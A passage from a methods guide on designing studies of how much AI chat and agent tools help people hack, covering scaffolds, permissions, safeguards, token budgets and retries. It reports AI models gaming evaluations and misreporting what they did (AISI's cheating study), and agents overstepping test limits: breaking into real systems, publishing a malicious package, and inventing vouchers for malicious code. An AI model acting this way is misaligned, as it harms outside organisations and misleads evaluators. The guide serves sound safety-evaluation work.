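| Scaffold | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |
| **Share of variance in individual attempts** | | |
| Model | Under 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Interaction | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Gap between best and worst scaffold, averaged over models** | 10 points | 3 points |

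The same 10-point difference can be reported as an effect of 0.7% or 88%. Percentage points are the most useful measure for an uplift study because uplift is also measured in percentage points.

The two experiments still differ on whether the model or the scaffold matters more, largely because of which models and scaffolds they compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models that were almost tied on a leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model. Neither experiment's shares apply to models and scaffolds in general.

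Scaffold quality explains more of the pattern than any other factor. The largest gaps involve a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning, never retries a failed command or wasn't designed for that kind of task. A simple scaffold can avoid these problems. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a shell, yet GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well in it as in scaffolds with more tools. Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in SEAL but no better than in METR's simple loop. The tasks and measures differed, but one reading is that a good simple scaffold can match Claude Code and that SEAL lowered the model's performance.

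**Task length** magnifies small advantages. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and a better scaffold raises the success rate of each step from 98% to 99%. Over 10 steps, the chance of finishing rises from 82% to 90%. Over 100 steps, it rises from 13% to 37%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks for this kind of reason. Real agents can recover from errors, so the effect is usually less extreme.

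**Model generation** has a less predictable effect. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved around 96% or 97% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Newer models may also handle errors that scaffolds once had to catch. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. GPT-6 Astra, though very capable, still lost more than a third of its score in the standard ARC scaffold, which deleted its reasoning.

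Noise can create apparent differences or hide real ones. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, pairs of models switched rank between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. Three of those switches depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how consistently scaffolds rank models on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, runs from 0 to 1. With enough tasks, it comes to:

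*reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance)*

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of scientific programming. A low estimate means the scaffold largely determines which model appears best, and a high one means different scaffolds rank the models similarly. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise. The web-browsing estimate is compatible with values from 0.004 to 0.577.

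Reliability in this sense doesn't measure how much a scaffold raises scores. A scaffold that added 20 points to every model's score would leave the rankings unchanged, but it could greatly change the gap between a chat arm and an agent arm. High inter-scaffold reliability therefore makes a benchmark safer for comparing models, but not necessarily for comparing interfaces.

Adding more tasks can't remove the uncertainty about scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. They also found signs that scaffolds change which tasks a model solves more than they change its overall score. That is a problem for uplift studies, which often use only a few exercises, because two scaffolds that do equally well on 100 challenges might do very differently on the three used in a study.

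### What changes on hacking tasks

The best evidence on hacking comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They tested AI agents and ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Scores depended on the severity and technical difficulty of the vulnerabilities that each participant or agent found. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submitting them. Five of the systems used GPT-5:

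| Scaffold | Score | Valid findings | How the run went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | Ran for 16 hours, with the first 10 scored |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Stopped in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | Stopped in just under 2 hours |
| MAPTA | – | 0 | Refused the task |
| Incalmo | – | 0 | Stalled early in a fixed sequence of steps |

With the same model, results ranged from no findings to a higher score than half of the professionals, so the scaffold can determine whether an agent is useful at all on a large network. The size of ARTEMIS's advantage over Codex is much less certain. Each system had only one scored run, and the team that ran the comparison had built ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS also had only two more valid findings than Codex or CyAgent, but the scoring system widened the gap by rewarding difficult findings.

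Some of ARTEMIS's advantage might also disappear in an agent arm. Codex stopped early with nobody there to tell it to continue, but a participant could ask it to keep looking.

ARTEMIS may also have made the choice of model more important. A second version, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents and a mixture of models supervising, scored 95.2, compared with 53.2 for the GPT-5 version. In CyAgent, replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 raised the score only from 19.4 to 23.6. If this pattern is real, researchers who used CyAgent would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered.

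Refusals depended on the scaffold too. GPT-5 refused the task in MAPTA but not in ARTEMIS, and Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code but not as an ARTEMIS sub-agent. Researchers can't assume that a model's safeguards will work the same way in both arms, so they should count refusals in each.

ARTEMIS's advantage almost disappeared on shorter tasks. With GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks, while CyAgent solved 45.9%. The gap may be a single task, since those percentages fit 18 and 17 out of 37. Lin and colleagues hadn't expected much improvement there, because ARTEMIS helps the model plan and organise long work but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. An uplift study built on short challenges may therefore find little difference between scaffolds that would perform very differently on a whole network.

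People can also make up for some of what a scaffold lacks. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that it had missed. It found three of them with the most detailed hints and one when it knew only which machine to examine. They made only one attempt at each level of hint, so the numbers are rough. But the results suggest that a skilled participant who knows where to look could do well with a mediocre scaffold, while a novice would depend more on the scaffold. A poor scaffold could therefore make agents appear to help experts more than novices.

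### Which scaffold to use

A research team can give every model the same minimal scaffold, use a commercial product or test several scaffolds. The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim.

| Choice | What the study can claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared minimal scaffold | How models compare under the same conditions | May hold some models back more than others |
| Commercial product | What people can do with that product and version | Does not separate the model from the product |
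| Several scaffolds | Whether the result holds across those designs | Needs many more runs or participants |

**A shared minimal scaffold** is easy to inspect, publish and keep unchanged for the whole study. It suits a claim such as "in this scaffold, novices did 15 points better with the new model than with the old one", but not a claim about the most that a model could help someone, because the scaffold may leave out features that the model relies on. The team can check for this by running each model alone on practice tasks, both in the shared scaffold and in its provider's own product. If only one model does far worse in the shared scaffold than in its provider's product, the shared scaffold biases the comparison against that model.

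A commercial product is the natural choice for measuring the package effect, since attackers use whole products. The provider may update it during the study, so researchers should fix the version or, if that isn't possible, record it for every session.

A team can use several scaffolds to check that its conclusion doesn't depend on one piece of software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds, with the tasks and stopping rules held constant. Doing this with people requires a large sample. If about half of the participants succeed, a trial needs roughly 390 people per scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rates. RAND's chatbot trial had 157 participants in total.

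The team can do most of this testing before recruiting anyone. It can run the model alone in three or four scaffolds, on tasks as long as those in the study, and repeat each run to see how much the scores vary by chance. It can then discard any scaffold that stalls, loses information or stops too early, and use one or two of the rest in the trial. The team still needs a short pilot with real users, because a scaffold that stops too early on its own may work well for someone who tells it to continue.

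A commercial agent that passes these tests is usually the best choice for studying how much agents help attackers today. A shared scaffold is better for studying what a new model adds, supplemented by some runs in each provider's own product. The chat software needs the same testing, because a chat window that silently drops earlier messages would make switching to an agent look more helpful than it is.

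## Setting shell, network and approval permissions

Research teams often cover permissions in a single sentence, such as "all participants used the same laptop". That describes what the participant's workstation allows, but not what the AI may do directly or who has to approve an action first. Chat and agent arms usually differ on both.

In the practice machine example, both participants have a workstation with a terminal, administrator rights and a network route to the target. The AI can use all of these through its shell in the agent arm, but none of them in a strict chat arm. The AI's permissions therefore differ between the arms even though the participants' rights are the same, because the model can use those rights only through a tool.

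An agent can also have fewer permissions than the participant using it. If its shell runs in a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) that can't connect to the practice machine, the participant has to run its network commands by hand, as they would in the chat arm.

### The permissions one at a time

**Running commands** is the most obvious difference, because the chat participant has to copy and run each one by hand. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a system called PentestGPT by typing each command it recommended into the attacking machine, which was slow enough that they ran three trials instead of their usual five. Novices would also make mistakes that experts avoid. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a case study of a novice starting capture-the-flag tasks, identifies complicated tools and opaque workflows as barriers and suggests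 that an agent lowers them by providing structure and guidance.

Researchers need both the chat log and the terminal history to find copying errors, because they have to compare what the AI suggested with what the person did. The live competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* recorded every prompt and response, which covers the AI's suggestions. A command that differs from the suggestion by one character is probably a copying error, but a changed address may be a correction.

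**Reading and writing files** takes judgement in chat, because the participant has to decide which files to upload and may not know that a dull configuration file matters. An agent can search the whole permitted folder. Limited file access shows up in chat logs as requests for files that the participant never uploads, or guesses at their contents, and in agent logs as blocked attempts to read or save something outside the folder. Researchers should clear the folder between sessions, since an agent is more likely than a person to find a previous participant's notes.

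**Installing software** requires administrator rights and a download source. If a program is missing, a novice in the chat arm may stop at the first error, while an agent without permission to install it may fill the log with failed attempts. The simplest remedy is to install a wide range of tools in advance and keep a local copy of a package repository for anything else, so that both arms have the same software without needing the internet.

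**Network access to the target** is easy to misconfigure because the participant and the AI may reach it by different routes. If the agent's connections time out while the participant's browser opens the target normally, the sandbox is blocking the agent.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three outside organisations in total. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the open connection. Before every session, a research team should therefore try to connect to permitted and forbidden addresses from both the participant's terminal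 and the AI's shell, and report the results rather than the intended settings.

**Web search** gives a chat participant tutorials and, for an old challenge, perhaps a complete published solution. An agent with web search can find the same solution faster. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, and searching online for solutions was a common method. AISI used another model to flag suspicious actions and had people review the transcripts. Asking the models about their actions was unreliable, because they did not consistently report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

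Copying a flag from a published solution completes the task, but it is poor evidence of hacking ability. Researchers can use new challenges, or search every browser history and agent log for known solutions. They have to apply the same rule to everyone, because they bias the comparison against the agent if they disqualify its run for finding a solution but don't check chat participants' browsers.

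**Acting without approval** mostly changes how long people wait. Suppose a task needs 200 commands that each run for 5 seconds. An agent that needs no approval takes about 17 minutes. If the participant takes 10 seconds to approve each command, the task takes 50 minutes. If a chat participant needs a minute to copy each command and paste back the result, it takes more than three and a half hours. All three would finish within an eight-hour session, but the chat participant would not finish within two hours. The measured interface effect therefore depends partly on the length of the session.

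Logs should record when the agent asked for approval and when the participant answered. Long gaps are idle time. Very short ones suggest that the participant approved without reading the request, in which case an arm that nominally requires approval differs little from one that doesn't.

### How much tools can change with the model fixed

Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, provide the most striking evidence that tools matter. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested Claude Sonnet 4 on each with two setups. The first gave the model a shell and a prompt prepared with an expert's help. The second gave it Incalmo, a toolkit in which the model chooses a broad task and specialised software carries it out. The model had five trials per network with each setup, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

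| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Shell | Incalmo toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where any trial captured an important machine or dataset | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where all five trials did so | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where the trials together captured everything important | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The toolkit mattered more than model size. On a subset of ten networks, smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models with a shell succeeded on two.

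But the model with a shell could already run commands on these networks. Incalmo mainly added expertise, through software that performed each task reliably. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of that software with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one component, it could still succeed on all three, depending on the component. Anthropic also acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that the networks had no active defenders. On the live university network discussed earlier, Incalmo stalled and found nothing.

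If a study gives such a toolkit only to the agent arm, part of the measured uplift will come from the people who wrote the toolkit. Installing it on every workstation is fairer, because chat participants can then run it by hand on the model's advice.

Newer models need this kind of help less. In an early round of the research, models with the toolkit fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four, but without it they failed almost completely. On one network, modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools stopped before finding its targets. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 4.5 completed the same attack with standard tools in two of five trials. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) took this result as a sign of faster progress than he had expected. Without the toolkit,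 however, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so a team planning a study now should measure how much the toolkit helps its own model rather than assume the effect is large or small.

An older experiment shows that extra tools don't always help. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on the same 40 capture-the-flag tasks with different tools but the same limits on turns and tokens. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

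| Setup | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shell | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Terminal that stays open for interactive programs | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Ordinary shell with web search | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Ordinary shell, without written planning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Both extra tools helped Claude slightly and hurt GPT-4o, but the changes amount to one to three tasks, and chance could easily account for them. Zhang, Perry and colleagues plausibly suggest that more options also complicate the work, which may outweigh the benefit for some models. Changing the prompt and not the tools, as in the last row, had about as large an effect.

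Repeating the experiment on the same tasks with a current model would reveal little. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a better tool could not raise its score. Studies need harder tasks to detect an effect of tools or permissions.

### Safeguards that differ between products

A model may have permission to run a command and still refuse to write it. Refusals come partly from the model's training and partly from classifiers, which are separate automated checks that can block a request or send it to another model. The refusals in RAND's trial all came from chatbots, and an agent product can have different safeguards even if it runs the same model.

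Rollout timing alone can cause this. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added extra cybersecurity checks to Codex and its API, the service through which other software calls the model, before the models reached ChatGPT. The checks can slow down or block a response. They can also apply to a whole account for a while after many flagged requests, and OpenAI planned for that status to carry over between Codex and ChatGPT. If participants share accounts, one person's session could slow down the next person's, even if the two are in different arms.

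Approved access for security work is another source of differences between the arms. As of late November 2026, OpenAI offered approved users fewer refusals through its Daybreak programme, but the setting was off by default and depended on the model and product. With GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's two main API routes always applied standard safeguards, while the other could apply the reduced ones. A team that built its chat window on the first route and its agent on the second could give the arms different safeguards without noticing. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, approval for an organisation's Claude account does not cover its API account, or vice versa.

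Automatic model switching is the most serious problem for a fixed-model design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back. Automatic switching is on by default in the Claude apps and Claude Code, but not in the API. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, Codex likewise sent some high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 earlier in 2026.

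Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent reads far more than most chat participants paste, so it may trigger the classifiers more often on the same task. In that case, a study that assigned Opus 5.5 to both arms would in practice compare Opus 5.5 in chat with a mixture of Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the agent.

To measure this, researchers need to log the model they requested, the model that answered, any refusal or block, and the delay for each response. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that records based on the requested model will be wrong whenever another model answers. After a first switch, later responses may show no marker of the change, but the usage record still identifies the model that answered. Logging sub-agents separately also helps, because one can switch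 models while the rest of the session does not.

The choice of denominator affects how refusals look. Suppose an agent makes 300 calls in a session and a chat participant sends 30 messages, and each meets three refusals. The rate is 1% per call for the agent and 10% for chat, yet both people were stopped three times. A report should therefore give, for each arm:

- the share of participants who met at least one refusal
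- the average number of refusals per session
- the share of responses that came from a different model
- the time that participants lost to checks and refusals

Researchers should keep participants in the main analysis even if the model refused some of their requests. People who get further into an attack may make more suspicious-looking requests, so excluding everyone who was refused could remove the most successful participants from one arm. Before recruiting, the team can run the study's tasks through both products and compare how often each refuses. If the rates differ a lot, researchers should report the result as the combined effect of the interface and safeguards.

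### Why open access is a poor way to match the arms

Giving everyone unrestricted internet access carries risks, although it seems an easy way to make the arms equal and is realistic, since attackers have the internet. AISI tested agents with open internet access for the sake of realism, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong that July.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 runs, agents acted on the live internet, outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm.

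The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine, out of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, but it isn't a general rate for agents, because most of the actions belonged to one long episode, some misconfigured prompts led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within its scope, and AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI concedes in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. These agents worked alone. A participant might have stopped them, but perhaps not if that person approved every action without reading it.

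The same network access can thus lead to very different conduct. Most chat participants would know without being told that a training exercise doesn't entitle them to deceive a stranger. In the same incident, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. If this happened in an uplift study, one participant's agent could help another's, and their results would no longer be independent.

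AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made similar changes since its own incidents. A security executive at the consultancy Accenture goes further, arguing in Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026) that physically disconnecting test systems from the internet "isn't optional anymore".

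Researchers have three main alternatives to open internet access. An isolated range is a closed practice network with no route to the outside. An allow-list lets the AI reach only named sites. A web snapshot is a saved collection of pages and search results that the AI can use offline.

| Access | Safety | Realism | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated range | High, if tests confirm that there is no way out | Low, because the AI can't look anything up | High, because nothing changes between sessions |
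| Allow-list | Depends on what the permitted sites accept | Fairly high, with live documentation and downloads | Moderate, because sites change |
| Web snapshot inside an isolated range | High, with the same tests | Moderate, because searches only find saved pages | High, and researchers can remove solutions beforehand |
| Open internet | Low | High | Low, because sites change and agents can leave things behind |

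An allow-list offers less protection if it includes sites that accept uploads. AISI's most serious case took place on GitHub, where programmers share code. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A researcher might well permit both sites for installing tools. The list should therefore allow only downloads, preferably from a local copy.

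A web snapshot inside an isolated range is usually the best choice for comparing chat with an agent. It is less realistic, but it gives the AI the same information in both arms and keeps an agent's mistakes inside the range. An allow-list is better for studying the package effect if looking up current information is an important part of the task.

Complete physical disconnection is possible only if the model runs on the researchers' own computers. With a commercial model, the chat window and the scaffold need a gateway that connects only to the provider, while the AI's shell stays inside the range. The team also has to turn off any web search or code container the provider runs, because these operate outside the range and would bypass the restriction.

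### A permission table for two arms

The table below lists the permissions for a study of the interface effect. The chat and agent arms use the same model, and the agent asks before acting on the workstation. Participants in every arm, including any no-AI arm, keep ordinary web access on a second computer, so the study still measures uplift over what people can do with a search engine.

| Permission | Participant, both arms | AI in the chat arm | AI in the agent arm | Who approves the agent's action |
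|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | Yes, in the terminal | No | Yes, in the workstation's shell | Participant, each time |
| Read files | Yes, in the task folder | Only what the participant uploads or pastes | Yes, in the task folder | Participant, each time |
| Write files | Yes, in the task folder | No | Yes, in the task folder | Participant, each time |
| Install software | Yes, from the local library | No | Yes, from the local library | Participant, each time |
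| Reach the practice network | Yes | No | Yes, through the shell | Participant, each time |
| Search the web | Ordinary browser on the second computer, with AI sites and known solutions blocked | Snapshot only | Same snapshot | Nobody |
| Reach other internet addresses | Only from the second computer | No | No | Nobody can approve it |
| Safeguards and account | A separate account for each person | Same access tier, automatic switching off | Same access tier, automatic switching off | Research team, before the session |

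The team can also estimate the effect of permissions by adding a third arm in which the agent runs commands, handles files, installs software and reaches the practice network without asking for approval. Every other setting stays the same.

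## Matching context handling, compute and retries

The permission table doesn't cover budgets, so two arms with the same model and permissions can still differ in how much earlier material the model has in context, how long it runs and how many attempts it gets. An agent usually gets more of all three. This can determine the result, because success on hacking tasks keeps rising at token budgets far beyond what a chat participant is likely to use.

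### What a chat session and an agent run use up

A long attack soon fills the model's context window, and compaction then replaces earlier turns with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model write a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the smallest window among the models they tested. This lets a run continue far longer, but the summary may omit something that matters later, such as an address the model has already ruled out.

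A chat participant can do something similar by hand by starting a new conversation, which discards everything they don't paste in again. This loses useful facts, but it can also remove a wrong theory that was steering the model's answers. For an interface comparison, both arms should have the same context window, compaction threshold and summary instructions, with any memory between conversations switched off. Researchers should record what participants choose to paste but not control it, because that choice is part of the interface.

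Agents use so many tokens mainly because the scaffold sends the history again with every call. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model reads this many in total:

*tokens read = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2*

An agent that takes 200 steps of 500 tokens builds up a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 10 million in total because it rereads the record at each step. A chat participant who goes through 30 exchanges of the same size builds up 15,000 tokens, and the model reads about 230,000. The agent's record is about 7 times as long as the chat's, but the model reads about 43 times as many tokens.

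Researchers can use a compute budget serially, on one long attempt that gives the model time to find and fix its mistakes, or in parallel, on several separate attempts, one of which may succeed. A chat session is serial and slow because the model works only when the participant sends a message. A participant could keep three chats open but would have to run the commands for all of them. An agent can keep working for hours, and one participant can start several copies of it.

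The arms also differ in how they submit answers. When a chat participant enters a flag and the checker rejects it, the participant decides whether to tell the model. A scaffold can let the model submit flags itself and return the result immediately, so the model can revise its approach and submit again while the participant does something else.

### How much a larger budget changes the score

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same scaffold on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the submission had been received. It could submit up to 999 times per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged that the first was repeating the same answer. The table gives average gains in percentage points. The columns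 overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit and limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from splitting the budget into ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
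| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

A larger token limit produced only small gains on the two software benchmarks because their usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the limit from a lower starting point, 1 million tokens, to 10 million improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A chat session that uses a few hundred thousand tokens is in the range where a larger budget improves performance most.

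The results without feedback are somewhat generous, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later abandoned it. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered success on most benchmarks. Every run used compaction, so the experiment can't show how much compaction contributed.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed two earlier AISI datasets in which the models found out when they had succeeded. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving at that limit. In the other, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the limit.

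AISI and Irregular had published a similar finding in March 2026. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, an arm with a tenth of the tokens would score about 18 points lower. Researchers can't use such a figure to correct a trial, though, because these agents worked alone, whereas a chat participant reads output and fixes errors without using tokens.

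The smooth average also hides what happens on single tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run. If a task takes about 20 million tokens nearly every time, ten runs of 2 million will all fail where one long run would succeed. An average over 100 tasks rises gradually because the tasks have different thresholds. An uplift study with three exercises has only three thresholds, so doubling its token limit might change nothing or might make a previously unsolvable exercise solvable.

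Longer tasks tend to have higher thresholds. An expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first and makes models look suited only to short ones. AISI measures this effect with time horizons like those described earlier, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on its narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

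Newer models gain more from large token budgets. AISI's estimate of the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A study that gives both arms the same tight limit could therefore underestimate what a newer model adds. AISI also found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator, so a novice could benefit by raising a spending limit.

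By late 2026, the best models had moved well past these tasks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that by May a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones in most attempts, with 100 million tokens each. In December came AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on the hardened company network mentioned earlier. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost:

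| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The models tied on success. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most half. With an eight-hour limit like the one in RAND's trial, most runs by either model would have failed. The time limit can therefore hide a real difference between conditions or create a large one. The absolute results call for some caution because AISI had switched off the safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

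### What retries do to a success rate

An attempt here means a fresh start on a task with a clean copy of the target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 56% with five attempts and 80% with ten. So if a chat participant has time for one attempt and an agent makes five, the agent arm will appear 41 points better even if the agent is no better at any single attempt.

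Real attempts are not independent, because the same person retries the same task with the same model. In the next table, the average chance of success on the first attempt is still 15%, but it varies between participants.

| Attempts | Everyone has a 15% chance each time | Half have a 30% chance each time, half have none | 15% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
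| 5 | 56% | 42% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% | 15% |

Retries help less when people's chances of success vary more, because those still trying are increasingly the ones who can't succeed. Models get stuck in a similar way. On three of the five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Starting over doesn't always help either, since three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run on the same total budget.

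Other influences push the success rate up. Participants learn from failed attempts, at least until they get tired. If nobody resets the target, a later attempt can also build on an earlier one, as happened in RAND's retest. Researchers therefore can't calculate a five-attempt success rate from a one-attempt rate and have to measure it by letting participants make all five attempts.

Capture-the-flag tasks favour retries because the checker confirms a right answer and rejects wrong ones without penalty, and one right answer is enough. This gives an advantage to whoever can try more often, usually the agent. In an open-ended penetration test, a wrong finding wastes the client's time and counts against the tester. A real intruder, like a capture-the-flag player, may know at once when an attack has worked, but every failed attempt risks alerting a defender. Unlimited retries against an unwatched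 target may therefore make agents look more useful than they would be against a defended one.

Flags should be long enough that nobody can guess them. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because a model with unlimited submissions could try every option. Exercises that ask for a short answer, such as the number of services on a machine, can be guessed the same way. A study that includes them should limit submissions in both arms.

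Reports also need to state how they combined the attempts. AISI reports an average success rate on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Cybench experiment described earlier counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Extra attempts raise the score when any success counts, but only make the estimate more precise when results are averaged. If each of five independent attempts had a 15% chance of success, the score would be about 15% with averaging and 56% if any success counted.

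### Four ways to equalise the arms

Researchers can give both arms the same participant time, tokens, money or attempts, but usually not all four. Suppose an attempt takes a participant with chat 4 hours and 1 million tokens, which cost $2, and a participant with an agent 1 hour and 10 million tokens, which cost $10. The agent's tokens are cheaper because more of them are repeated text, which providers usually charge less for. Each attempt in either arm has an independent 15% chance of success, so the agent makes attempts faster but not more likely to succeed.

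| Matched on | Chat arm | Agent arm | Success in chat | Success with agent | Apparent effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours of participant time | 2 attempts, 2M tokens, $4 | 8 attempts, 80M tokens, $80 | 28% | 73% | +45 points |
| 10M tokens | 10 attempts, 40 hours, $20 | 1 attempt, 1 hour, $10 | 80% | 15% | −65 points |
| $10 in model charges | 5 attempts, 20 hours, 5M tokens | 1 attempt, 1 hour, 10M tokens | 56% | 15% | −41 points |
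| 2 attempts | 8 hours, 2M tokens, $4 | 2 hours, 20M tokens, $20 | 28% | 28% | 0 points |

The people and tools are the same in every row, yet the agent appears very helpful, harmful or useless depending on what the researchers held equal. Real differences would be smaller, since attempts aren't independent and few volunteers would spend 40 hours in a chat window, but the direction could still change. If both arms had eight hours and 10 million tokens, the chat arm would have time for two attempts, the agent arm would have enough tokens for only one, and the agent would look 13 points worse.

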